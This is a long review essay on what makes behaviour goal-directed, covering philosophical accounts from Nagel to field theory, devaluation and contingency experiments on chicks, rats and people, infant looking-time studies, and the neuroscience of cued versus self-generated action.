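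- Perhaps at least two independent forces must restore the system to its goal. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets that condition.
- Perhaps the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones. This excludes the pendulums, but it also excludes the kidneys, because healthy kidneys adjust to match the disturbance.

In response to criticism by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel amended the last of these. He now disregarded any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, since no law of nature connects them. The engine corrects its speed only because of how its makers put it together.

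Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl. If we shatter it, a nudge no longer produces a force that brings the marble back, so the bowl's structure was partly responsible for the match. This seems right, so Nagel's condition does not work as he stated it.

Nagel could still have distinguished the two cases by pointing out that the governor detects an error and corrects it in separate steps. If we disconnect the governor from the steam valve but leave it attached to the engine, its arms will go on rising and falling with the engine's speed, but it will no longer correct that speed. The bowl has no separate detection step, because nothing registers how far the marble has moved before the slope pushes it back.

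Bedau considers a related proposal, that the link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. He responds by imagining an absurdly complicated pendulum, with a magnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a good answer to the requirement of complexity, but it doesn't refute a requirement of separate detection, because nothing in the pendulum registers how far the bob is from rest. That second requirement, however, concerns what is inside the system. The car and the marble follow the same curve, so anyone who uses separate detection to distinguish them is no longer defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone.

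Bedau draws a different lesson. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but now its behaviour contributes to a goal, because balance is good for the creature. He therefore thinks that the ordinary marble lacks a goal at least partly because its behaviour doesn't benefit anything. This is close to the enactivists' condition of normativity. The view probably needs some qualification, since a gambler who gets round every obstacle his family puts between him and the casino has a goal, even if reaching it only harms him. Bedau could reply that being able to pursue what we want generally benefits us, although value would then be only loosely connected to any particular goal.

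### Missing goals and surplus goals

Even if the view could exclude the marble, it would face other objections. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon swimming back to the stream where it was born after that stream has dried up. The salmon is pursuing a goal that no longer exists and so can't send it signals. This is a problem for the view if goal-directed behaviour needs signals from the goal.

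Nagel's account seems to do better, since it depends on what the salmon would do in other circumstances. The salmon would reach the stream if there were one. But it would also reach a fish farm built on the same spot, and nobody thinks a fish farm is its goal.

People often fail to persist towards their goals, too. A man may decide to learn the violin, hold that goal for a week, and give up after one lesson without overcoming a single obstacle. As Okasha says, we count such human actions as goal-directed because they come from a conscious representation of the goal, not because they closely resemble the regulation of body temperature. Faulty systems cause the opposite problem. A broken thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 30 degrees instead of 20 is persistent and plastic about 30, so on a purely behavioural account 30 is its goal.

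The same behaviour can also fit more than one goal. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. In an ordinary pond, the same movements keep the light steady and keep the plankton away from predators, so watching them does not show which is the goal. Wright's answer was to experiment with artificial light, which changes the light without changing the conditions that usually vary with it.

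Such tests help, but their results can be surprising. When a car returns to 100 km/h, its wheels also return to a certain rate of turning. To find out which of the two a cruise control is correcting, we could fit larger tyres. If it works by counting turns of the wheels, the wheels will return to their old rate and the car will travel faster than 100. The test would then show that the system corrects the rate of turning, though the driver would say she had set a speed. Okasha allows that appealing to hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it would be better to stop relying on behaviour alone and look inside the system.

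### A goal inside the system

Woodfield (1976), in *Teleology*, had already reached a similar conclusion. As Okasha reports his view, our core idea of goal-directedness involves wanting something, and we extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Because this inner state represents the goal, a salmon can be directed towards a stream that has dried up, just as a person can look for a shop that has closed. The view also helps with the surplus goals, since the salmon may represent a stream without representing a fish farm.

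Woodfield's proposal again requires something inside the system, but it does not require the trigger to be there. A change in sea temperature could trigger the salmon's journey, and the salmon would still be heading for whatever it represents as its goal.

Nagel objected that a tadpole develops into a frog without being in any state much like a desire. Okasha thinks this is a strong point, but that Woodfield's idea could survive in a weaker form. Cognitive scientists often say that parts of an organism represent things without the organism being aware of it. A system could compare such a representation with its actual state and then change that state. Some animals work this way, although it is less clear that a tadpole's genes represent a frog.

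A cruise control stores the number 100 and subtracts the actual speed from it, so it fits this description well. The Watt governor is harder to classify. No part of it stores a speed, and the speed it maintains depends on the weight of its arms and how they connect to the valve. If these features represent the speed, one could also say that the shape of a bowl represents its lowest point, and the marble would have a goal. If they do not, the governor has no goal, and perhaps the tadpole has none either. The second result seems better, because our intuition that the marble has no goal is firmer than our intuitions about the governor.

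A stored goal can also come from somebody else. Ball (2023) says in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that a programmed robot has only pseudo-agency because its designer imposed its goal. Similarly, the driver chose the car's goal of 100 km/h. This is a reason to deny that the car is an agent, but the car can still be goal-directed.

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, guides it to an endpoint. He thought it essential that the program initiates the process, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Of all the writers in this debate, he comes closest to saying that goal-directed behaviour must start from within. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed and yet has no goal. Okasha adds that genes often become active only in response to conditions around them, which is hard to reconcile with the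 idea that a genetic program starts the process.

Okasha is not sure that goal-directed processes have anything in common. If they share no inner feature, he thinks they do not form a natural kind. We may group them only because they all remind us of a person trying to do something.

### Direction from a larger structure

The biologist Daniel McShea explains persistence and plasticity differently. In 2012 he argued that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that directs it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call this structure a field. A field must be physical, surround the thing it directs, and be able to act on that thing wherever it goes. The thing's internal mechanisms are necessary too, but in their view only the field gives direction.

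They discuss dung beetles, which roll balls of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal them. A beetle needs to go in a straight line, or it might circle back to the pile. When researchers put shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky, the beetles became disoriented. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines. The beetle's behaviour is persistent because the sky can still guide it back on course if it strays.

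"Outside" here means outside the thing that the field directs. In an embryo, the field can be a chemical gradient that directs cells and is part of the organism. Babcock and McShea also count a person's wants and intentions as fields that guide her behaviour. So the theory does not imply that human goals come from outside human beings, although it uses the word "field" much more broadly than usual.

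Babcock and McShea have recently tried to show that the theory extends to the migration of caribou, which move partly to get away from mosquitoes. A mosquito is much smaller than a caribou, but the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds at their summer peak, and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one animal. They argue that a population of this size acts like a chemical gradient and drives the herd towards places with fewer insects. In other work, they use the theory to question common dichotomies about goals, such as a sharp division between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that cannot.

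Field theorists accept that the marble is goal-directed, though only minimally, because it is so simple. The Aeon essay *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* extends the theory to falling rocks. Nagel would have said that a concept this broad is useless. Babcock and McShea reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that "field" is no more permissive than "mechanism", which scientists find useful. This position is consistent, but it depends mostly on the account of degrees, which has to explain why a turtle is so much more goal-directed than a rock.

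Other critics think the theory leaves out what is special about organisms. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) groups it with views that explain the ends of living beings without mentioning norms, and describes it as modelling every system on an artifact.

The claim that only the field gives direction has a simpler problem. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. This helps explain how a turtle can swim towards a missing goal, because the field would still be there if the sea had washed the beach away. But two turtles from different beaches can meet in the same patch of ocean and then swim off in different directions. The magnetic field around them is the same, so although each turtle can use it to work out where it is, the difference in where they are going must come from the turtles.

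## How acting towards a goal differs from reaching it by accident

A man dozing in a chair has a muscle spasm, and his arm hits a wall switch and turns on the light. The next evening a woman finds the room dark and flicks the same switch. Her arm could move exactly as his did, and the light comes on both times, but only she acts in order to turn it on.

Where the two movements started does not explain the difference. The man's spasm began in his own nerves and nothing in the room set it off, so it meets even the spontaneity requirement, as the nervous climber's slip did. If the woman had acted because a friend asked for some light, she would still have been aiming to turn the light on.

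Suppose an electrician has rewired the switch so that it sets off a fire alarm. The man's arm would still have jerked. The woman would have left the switch alone if she had known about the change, but otherwise she would have flicked it and set off the alarm. So her movement depends on what she has learned about the switch, and only indirectly on what the switch does. Psychologists use the same idea to test whether an animal is acting towards a goal. They change what a movement leads to, or how much the animal wants the outcome, let the animal find out, and see whether it behaves differently.

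### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a narrow runway with a food cup they had already eaten from. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick for 20 control chicks and twice as far for 20 experimental chicks, which could reach it only by walking away and letting it catch up.

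Let g be the gap between chick and cup, and k the distance the cup moves for each centimetre the chick moves. If the chick walks a distance d towards the cup, then:

new gap = g − d + kd = g − (1 − k)d

Each centimetre the chick walks towards the cup narrows the gap by half a centimetre when k is 0.5 and widens it by a centimetre when k is 2. At the nearest starting point the cup was 7.6 cm away, so to reach it a control chick had to walk 15.2 cm towards it and an experimental chick 7.6 cm away from it.

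If we assume for simplicity that a chick walks towards the cup at a speed proportional to the gap, with a constant a, the gap changes like this:

dg/dt = −a(1 − k)g

For the control chicks, this is the same equation as the cruise control's, but with the correction at half its usual strength. The correction's sign is reversed for the experimental chicks, so the harder they try to close the gap, the faster it grows.

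Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a minute on each trial to reach the cup. For half of the chicks in each condition only the cup moved, and for the rest everything they could see moved with it. They succeeded on these percentages of trials:

| What moved | Half as far as the chick | Twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 99% | 35% |
| All the visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

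When Hershberger turned the motor off at the end, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials. The experimental chicks had therefore not lost interest in the food or forgotten how to get to it.

The way the chicks failed is also good evidence that they were heading for the cup. Most of them chased it down the runway, so its position was controlling where they walked. A chick that was merely repeating a walk that usually ended at food would have stopped where the cup used to be. Hershberger's explanation follows the psychologist William Powers, who held that animals act to control what they perceive. On this explanation, the chick is trying to make the cup look larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally has that effect.

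One chick did much better than the rest, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood tall, so that it seemed to be looking over the cup, and sidestepped until it faced a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the food. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon stopped and went back to sidestepping. Hershberger thinks it had found a way to avoid the reversed feedback rather than learned to approach food by walking away from it.

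### Food that has made a rat ill

Hershberger changed what walking led to, while Adams and Dickinson changed how much the animal wanted the result in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Later, with no lever to press, the rats ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. In one group the illness followed the pellets, and after several pairings these rats ate fewer of them. In the comparison group the pellets and the illness came at separate times. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the comparison group did.

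The lever delivered nothing in the test, which matters because a rat that still got pellets could have pressed, tasted something it now disliked and pressed less from then on, without having any goal in mind. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times: that pressing brings pellets and that these pellets are nasty. A simple connection between seeing the lever and pressing it would not produce this result, because nothing had happened at the lever to weaken the connection.

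*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a later version of the experiment that tests whether an aversion to pellets makes a rat less active in general. Rats learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and the experimenter lets them eat one of the foods until they are full. They then cut back mainly on the action that used to produce that food, whereas a general loss of energy would have affected both actions.

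Extensive practice changes the result. According to *Investigating habits*, rats press less for food they no longer want if their training stopped soon after they mastered the task. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back in this way, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, meaning that the surroundings now trigger it whether or not the rat wants the food.

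Dickinson suggested that habit formation depends on whether a rat still experiences a link between how fast it presses and how much food it gets, as well as on the number of rewards. A well-trained rat presses and receives food at steady rates, so it no longer has much experience of pressing less and getting less. A rat also gets little of this experience early in training if the lever delivers food only after an unpredictable delay, because extra presses during the delay produce nothing. Rats trained in this way tend to form habits sooner than rats whose food depends on how many times they press.

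### A belief and a desire

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed using tests like these to decide when an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation, meaning that the animal acts because it believes the action produces a certain outcome and wants that outcome. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends the proposal against the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff.

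Changing the value of the outcome tests for the desire. To test for the belief, experimenters change the link between the act and the outcome. A common measure of this link is:

contingency = P(food if the rat presses) − P(food if it does not)

If a rat has a 5% chance of food in the next second when it presses and no chance when it doesn't, the contingency is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free food, so that a rat that does nothing also has a 5% chance, the contingency falls to zero. A rat that understands this has no reason to keep pressing, although food follows its presses as often as before. Experimenters can also make the contingency negative with an omission schedule, in which pressing cancels food that would otherwise have arrived.

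*Controlling one's world* describes a test of this kind with marmosets that had learned two actions, each of which earned a different juice. When the researchers gave the monkeys one of the juices for free, they less often performed the action that earned that juice. They did not reduce that action in the same way when they got the other juice for free, so the free juice had not simply distracted them or filled them up.

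A devaluation test, which checks whether an animal works less for a food that has lost its value, may not be enough to show that the animal is acting because of what its action will achieve. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, researchers gave rats MK-801, a drug that disrupts memory, in connection with a session that reactivated their memory of pressing a lever for food. These rats still responded to changes in the food's value, but were less sensitive to changes in whether pressing produced it. The paper suggests that they may have been approaching something they associated with food, which animals also do less when the food loses its value.

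The chicks fail this standard, because a chick that wanted the food and knew that walking away would bring it closer should have walked away. Allen and Bekoff objected that a strategy can be reasonable without working every time. The experimental chicks reached the food on roughly 30% of trials, which might have been enough for them to keep believing that they could get food by approaching it.

Heyes and Dickinson reply with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a light signals food. They put it on an omission schedule, so that pecking at the light cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked and got no food, until it no longer took the light as a signal for food and stopped pecking. Because it had stopped, the food returned, and the pigeon began pecking again. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it should not have started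 again after receiving food only when it held back.

This is a good reply for the pigeon, but the chicks' behaviour is harder to interpret. When only the cup moved, the chicks improved for a time and then got worse. Hershberger thinks they learned to walk to the glitter tape, where the cup would meet them, and then began turning towards the cup before they reached the tape. So they may have had two competing aims, rather than a single response that success kept restoring.

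Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can decisively refute the claim that an animal has a certain belief or desire. Heyes and Dickinson agree and give an example from Dickinson's work. Rats that have been pressing for sugar solution do not press more once they are thirsty rather than hungry, unless they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Until then, they may not know that it is worth having when they are thirsty. An experimenter who expected them to press more, and did not realise this, would wrongly conclude that the pressing had no goal.

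Allen and Bekoff wanted experimenters to pay more attention to how animals live in the wild, and Heyes and Dickinson's answer seems strongest on this point. If walking towards food always brought a chick's ancestors closer to it, chicks could have evolved to walk towards food without understanding what walking achieves. In a farmyard, such a chick would look exactly like one that knew what it was doing. Experimenters can tell the two apart only in an artificial situation where the usual movement has an unusual effect.

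Here is how the tests sort the different cases, if everything works as Heyes and Dickinson suppose:

| Behaviour | Does it change when the outcome loses its value? | Does it change when the act stops producing the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Spasm that hits a switch | no | no |
| Habitual lever press | little or not at all | little or not at all |
| Pecking at a signal for food | yes | only while the signal stops predicting food |
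| Lever press with food as its goal | yes | yes |

The rat's habit is not an accident, even though it looks like the man's spasm in the table. The rat presses only because pressing used to bring food, and that history is a structuring cause in Dretske's sense. The man would have had his spasm even if his arm had never touched a switch.

Hershberger therefore draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Heyes and Dickinson about the same chicks. Hershberger takes the chase to show that the chicks were guiding their movements by the cup and failed because the experiment had reversed the effect of their corrections. If goal-directedness is correction towards an end, reaching the cup was plainly their goal, and in a normal runway they would have shown the persistence and plasticity that Nagel required. Heyes and Dickinson require the animal to know what its own movement achieves, which the chicks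 apparently did not. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "goal". Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that no single model fits every case and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. That seems the best way to describe the chicks, which certainly did not reach the food by luck when the cup stayed still.

An animal might pass both tests without having beliefs much like a human's. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that theories built from simple associations can capture decisions based on beliefs and desires. In one such theory, thinking of an outcome reminds the animal of the action that used to produce it. In another, the animal first thinks of an action, which reminds it of the outcome. The tests show that an animal's knowledge of the outcome affects what it does, but they don't show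 what form that knowledge takes.

### Habits, cues and people who still want the snack

*Stimulus control of habits* provides evidence that an action with an outside trigger need not be a habit, even though surroundings and cues do set off habits. Rats learned to make different responses to different cues, and in one experiment they followed the cue while also responding less for food that had lost its value. The paper suggests that the cue did more than produce a response. The rats may have used it to tell which response would produce the food at that moment, much as a driver uses a green light to tell that going forward will now get her across the junction.

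Habits have been surprisingly hard to create in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Some trained for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing, as rats do after long training.

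de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to get this sort of result, two of them with Tricomi's own task. In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine and told the students so. A student with a strong habit should have gone on pressing the pedal for that wrist, but extra training did not make students more likely to do so.

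Two later teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But most participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had filled up on. The teams suggested that the task produced habits so effectively that one day was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*: many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it during the test and could keep it for later. Some may have been bored, or thought they were supposed to earn as many rewards as possible. To avoid these problems, the researchers used money. They trained 55 participants for one day and 52 for three, then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Longer training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped responding for the reward that would cost them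 money. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found that people had pressed more if eating the snack had put them off it less.

This explanation is persuasive, partly because it predicts which people will persist. It also shows a weakness in the devaluation test. Someone who keeps pressing may have stopped caring what the press achieves, or may have a goal the experimenter has not thought of. With a rat, the experimenter can at least check whether it will still eat the food. Changing the link between act and outcome does not avoid the difficulty. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test did not reveal habits in people either.

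People may still form habits as rats do but be better at overriding them. In some experiments, participants who have to answer very quickly make the response they have practised, even when it is now wrong, but answer correctly when they have more time. If people do override habits in this way, whether a person's movement has a goal can depend on whether she had an extra fraction of a second to think.

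### What infants take to have a goal

How people recognise goals in others is a separate question. David Premack proposed in 1990 that infants distinguish objects that move by themselves from objects that move only when pushed, and see the self-moving ones as acting intentionally. If he was right, people would perceive goal-directed movement as starting from within from infancy, long before they have a theory about it.

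Researchers test such claims by timing how long infants look, since infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. In a 1995 experiment, György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed twelve-month-olds a cartoon of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. They seem to have thought that the small circle wanted to reach the large one, and expected it to take the shortest way.

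The small circle in that cartoon moved by itself, so the result was consistent with Premack's proposal. Gergely Csibra and colleagues removed this cue in 1999. Their circle was already moving when it came in from the edge of the screen, so the infants could not tell whether it had started by itself or been thrown. Nine- and twelve-month-olds still looked longer at the needless detour once the barrier was gone. Infants of this age apparently do not need a movement to start from within to see it as having a goal, as long as it is a sensible way to reach some end in the circumstances.

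Younger infants may need more cues to see a goal. In 2005, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself and repeatedly went up to a cone rather than a cylinder. After the two objects changed places, the infants looked longer if the box went to the cylinder, which suggests they had taken the cone to be its goal. When the cone had at first been the only object there, infants did not show this difference, even though the box was just as clearly moving by itself. In 2008, Csibra reported that infants of six and a half months attributed a goal to a box that got round an obstacle by different routes. Self-propulsion may help infants of this age, but they also seem to need some sign that the object is choosing its goal or adjusting its path.

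*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) suggests why goal-directed action might not have to begin inside the agent. Suppose we say that someone crossed the road because she wanted to be on the other side. The paper argues that we judge this explanation by asking whether wanting to be there justifies crossing in the circumstances, not whether she could have crossed without wanting to, even though the explanation seems to name an earlier state that caused her to cross. An infant could make a similar judgement about the circle and the barrier without knowing anything about what happens inside the circle.

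These experiments count against the claim that the concept of a goal includes, from the beginning, the idea that action starts inside the agent. They are weaker evidence if the infants looked longer for some other reason, such as a preference for curved paths, although control displays without a useful barrier make that less likely. Even if the researchers are right about what infants think, infants can be wrong about what has a goal. The small circle was a shape on a screen, and the person who made the cartoon determined its path. Finding out whether a chick or a rat has a goal requires experiments on the animal itself.

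## Whether an external cue makes an action less the agent's own

Infants can apparently take an object to have a goal without seeing it start by itself. In many experiments on voluntary action, neuroscientists have used a stricter standard, counting a movement as voluntary only if no light or sound prompted it. By this standard, a driver who moves off when the traffic light turns green would not be acting voluntarily.

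### Libet's three criteria

Benjamin Libet's work did much to spread this standard. In 1983, he and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the wish to move. They counted an act as voluntary if it arose endogenously (from within the person, not in response to an external cue), if nothing external compelled it, and if the person felt that she was acting on her own initiative and was free to start or not.

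The sprinter's start fails the first criterion, the spontaneity requirement, but meets the other two, since nobody forces her to run and she presumably feels free to stay in her blocks. Conversely, a prisoner whose captors have told him to sign a confession by midnight can choose when to sign, so no cue triggers his signature, but he still signs under compulsion.

Commentators disagree about which causes Libet meant to exclude from a free choice. Slors (2019), in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition*, reports that Markus Schlosser takes him to exclude only external causes. On this reading, a free choice has causes, all of them inside the person. Friederike Schüür and Patrick Haggard think he wanted to exclude internal causes as well. A participant in his experiment has no reason or preference for moving now rather than a second later,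 so only some inner self is left to settle the moment. Slors is not sure that the two readings conflict, because one could call this self an internal cause.

The wording of the criteria supports Schlosser's reading, since they mention only external cues and compulsion, but the task fits Schüür and Haggard's reading better, because it removes every reason for preferring one moment to another. Philosophers use the term "liberty of indifference" for the freedom to choose when nothing favours either option. Schlosser accepts that people have it but thinks it is uninteresting, because the choices we care about are ones we make for reasons.

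Libet's participants were also less free of outside influence than they seem, since an experimenter had asked them to move. Slors suggests that the intention that mattered was the one they formed when they agreed to follow the instructions. It prepared them to respond to some internal trigger, perhaps a random fluctuation in brain activity, much as the sprinter's training prepares her to respond to the gun.

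### Monkeys with and without a cue

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) describes how researchers usually study the difference a cue makes. In the cued condition, a participant might have to press a button whenever a red dot appears. In the self-generated condition, she makes much the same movement but chooses when to press, which button to press, or whether to press at all. The researchers compare her brain activity in the two conditions.

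Passingham, Bengtsson and Lau (2010), in *Medial frontal cortex*, argue that self-generated actions depend especially on the supplementary motor area and the pre-supplementary motor area just in front of it. Both areas lie on the medial surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The premotor cortex, on the outer side of the brain, matters more when a cue specifies the action.

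Their strongest evidence comes from monkeys. In one experiment, researchers removed both medial areas on both sides of the brain and tested the animals in the dark, so that nothing they saw could prompt them. The monkeys made few movements of their own accord, but they moved fairly normally when they had to respond to a tone. Damage to the premotor cortex had a very different effect:

| Task | Medial areas removed | Premotor cortex damaged |
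|---|---|---|
| Moving without a cue | few movements | about the usual number, but less accurate |
| Learning to pull, turn and lift in order, from memory | failed | learned without difficulty |
| Choosing a movement according to a colour | no more errors than normal | severe impairment |

The monkeys with medial damage did well with the colours while those with premotor damage failed, so the medial damage probably did not just make them worse at difficult tasks. The opposite patterns suggest that the two areas have different functions. However, the colours indicated which movement to make, whereas the tone indicated when to move. The premotor damage may therefore have impaired the monkeys' memory of what each colour meant rather than their general ability to respond to a cue.

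Recordings from single cells show a less tidy division. In one study, 89% of the cells in the supplementary motor area fired mainly or only when a monkey started a movement by itself, but so did 39% of those in the premotor cortex. In another, monkeys pressed keys in a memorised order or in the order the keys lit up. More medial cells were active in the memory condition and more premotor cells in the visual one, though both areas had cells that fired in both conditions. When researchers temporarily inactivated the medial areas with a drug, monkeys could still follow visual cues but were much worse at memorised sequences.

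Brain imaging in people similarly shows that the medial areas are active during cued movements, though their activity starts earlier when people initiate the movement themselves. Patients with damage that includes the supplementary motor area are also slower to react to a light, perhaps because they prepare less well. So the medial areas contribute to cued action, even if self-generated action depends on them more.

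### Four other explanations of the difference

A self-generated task may differ from a cued one in more than the absence of a cue. Passingham and colleagues discuss four possible confounds, which are other differences between the tasks that might explain the results:

- Memory. People who have to choose freely often take this to mean choosing at random, so they keep track of their recent choices. This could explain some of the activity in their prefrontal cortex, but the monkeys in the dark had no such instruction.
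- Routine. Responding to a light soon becomes automatic, while deciding for oneself does not. When Lau and others made the cued task less routine, the difference in prefrontal activity disappeared, but the pre-supplementary motor area was still more active in the self-generated task.
- Conflict. If several actions are possible, they may compete. Lau's group compared free choice with a task in which symbols on either side of a central one call for the wrong response. Free choice activated the pre-supplementary motor area, while the conflicting symbols activated part of the anterior cingulate cortex, further down the medial surface.
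- Complexity. A person who acts without a cue may simply be responding to a more complicated set of conditions.

The first three explanations probably account for some, but not all, of the imaging results. The fourth is harder to rule out because it casts doubt on the contrast itself.

We may also learn little about ordinary action from people pressing a button for no reason. Bonicalzi and Haggard describe an experiment by Khalighinejad and colleagues in which people had a reason to press. Participants waited for a display of dots to start drifting left or right, and earned points by reporting the direction. They could press a button to skip to the next trial, which made sense when the wait was long because they knew the session would last only an hour. Their brain activity became less variable from about one and a half seconds before a skip, and this drop was larger for skips they chose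 than for skips in response to a signal. Choosing when to act therefore seems to involve some distinctive preparation, even when people have a reason to act.

### The dispute over the word "internal"

The neurologist Parashkev Nachev and colleagues had raised the problem of complexity in 2008, and Passingham's group rewrote much of their paper in response to his criticisms. Nachev was not satisfied, and he and Husain published a comment on the paper, *Action and the fallacy of the 'internal'* (2010). Passingham and his colleagues replied the same year.

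When a monkey moves without a cue from the experimenter, we know only that the experimenter did not prompt the movement. Calling the cue "internal" can wrongly suggest that we have also identified something inside the monkey that did. Passingham and colleagues concede that talk of inner cues is vague, and they list some conditions that could prompt a self-generated action: a certain amount of time has passed, the animal has just finished the previous movement in a sequence, it has a goal in mind, the goal has lost its value, or an expected reward has failed to arrive.

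This list makes the idea of self-generation more specific, but some of the items on it are external. Suppose a monkey has been getting peanuts by pulling a handle. One day no peanut comes, so the monkey tries turning the handle instead. The missing peanut is an event in the monkey's surroundings, just as a tone is.

Passingham and colleagues have a good answer to this. On their definition, an action can be self-generated even if something external triggers it, as long as external cues do not "uniquely specify the response". The missing peanut prompts the monkey to do something different but does not determine what it does. They also mention a task in which people hear or read a noun and have to produce a related verb. A participant given "cake" might say "eat", "bake" or "cut", so the noun narrows her options but leaves her to choose among them. They conclude that the difference between self-generated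 and cued action is often one of degree. They leave to future research whether medial activity depends on how fully the cues specify the action.

On this definition, the laboratory contrast no longer supports the spontaneity requirement. A chess player, for example, knows it is her turn when her opponent has moved. Her reply has an external trigger, but it is about as self-generated as an action can be.

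### Two pathways and one agent

Evidence from monkeys gives some support to the idea that the brain has separate pathways for cued and self-generated action, which converge on the primary motor cortex before the signal reaches the muscles. Separate pathways would not show that the agent is less involved in a cued action, or that the action is less the agent's own. A woman's left and right hands also depend on different parts of her brain, but what she does with her left hand is no less her own doing.

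According to Bonicalzi and Haggard, electrically stimulating the medial areas during brain surgery can give patients an urge to move, or produce movements they regard as their own. Stimulating the primary motor cortex may make them feel that someone else imposed the movement. One might infer that the agent's own contribution is made through the medial pathway.

The evidence from brain stimulation is weak. In *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2014), Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker point out that, in the best-known study, stimulation produced an urge to move at only 15 of the 129 sites where it had an effect. A stronger current sometimes moved a different limb from the one the patient had felt an urge to move. The experiments also do not show that people feel like bystanders when they respond to a cue, because direct stimulation of the motor cortex bypasses whatever a person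 normally does in responding to a cue such as a light.

Like Steward, Nachev and Hacker appeal to a two-way power, and they count a movement as voluntary if the person can make it or refrain. When a tap below the knee is followed by a kick, the kick is an involuntary reflex if she could not have kept her leg still. Otherwise she chose to kick, and the tap was merely her signal. *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (Nachev and Hacker 2015), a reply to commentaries on the earlier paper, applies this to someone who moves her eyes in the direction of arrows on a screen. She retains control even though an arrow prompts each movement, because she could look elsewhere at any time.

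Ben-Yami (2014), in *Voluntary action and neural causation*, offers a fuller set of tests of whether an action is voluntary. We can ask whether the person could do it or abstain on request, do it sooner or later if she had a reason, and do it faster, more slowly or in some other way. She should also know what she is doing and not be surprised by it. A man who bangs his fist on a table acts voluntarily if he would have held back had someone warned him. What happened in his brain may not reveal whether he would have, so Ben-Yami thinks brain activity can be only indirect evidence of whether an action is voluntary.

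The sprinter easily passes most of these tests. She can stay in her blocks if her coach asks her to ignore the next shot, or run at half speed if she is saving energy. Once she hears the gun in a race, she may have too little time to hold back, but she could have decided beforehand not to go. The frog has much the same control over its strike.

Some cues take away a person's control. Nachev and Hacker imagine a man who cannot help draining a glass of wine when he sees one, but only if he has encountered some other sight or smell earlier in the day. He might not realise that he lacks control, because on most days he can leave the wine alone. To find out, we would have to recreate the conditions that compel him and see whether he can ever hold back. He differs from the sprinter because he cannot refrain, not because he responds to an external cue, since she responds to one too.

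### Self-generated action without an inner self

Schüür and Haggard (2011), in *What are self-generated actions?*, find two definitions of self-generated action in the work of Passingham's group. The first is that the action is operant, B. F. Skinner's term for behaviour that is not a response to an external stimulus. A dog that comes over when it sees food is responding to a stimulus, whereas one that wanders over of its own accord is showing operant behaviour. Internal cues such as hunger or elapsed time can still prompt an operant action. The second definition is that the action is underdetermined, meaning that no cue, internal or external, specifies it.

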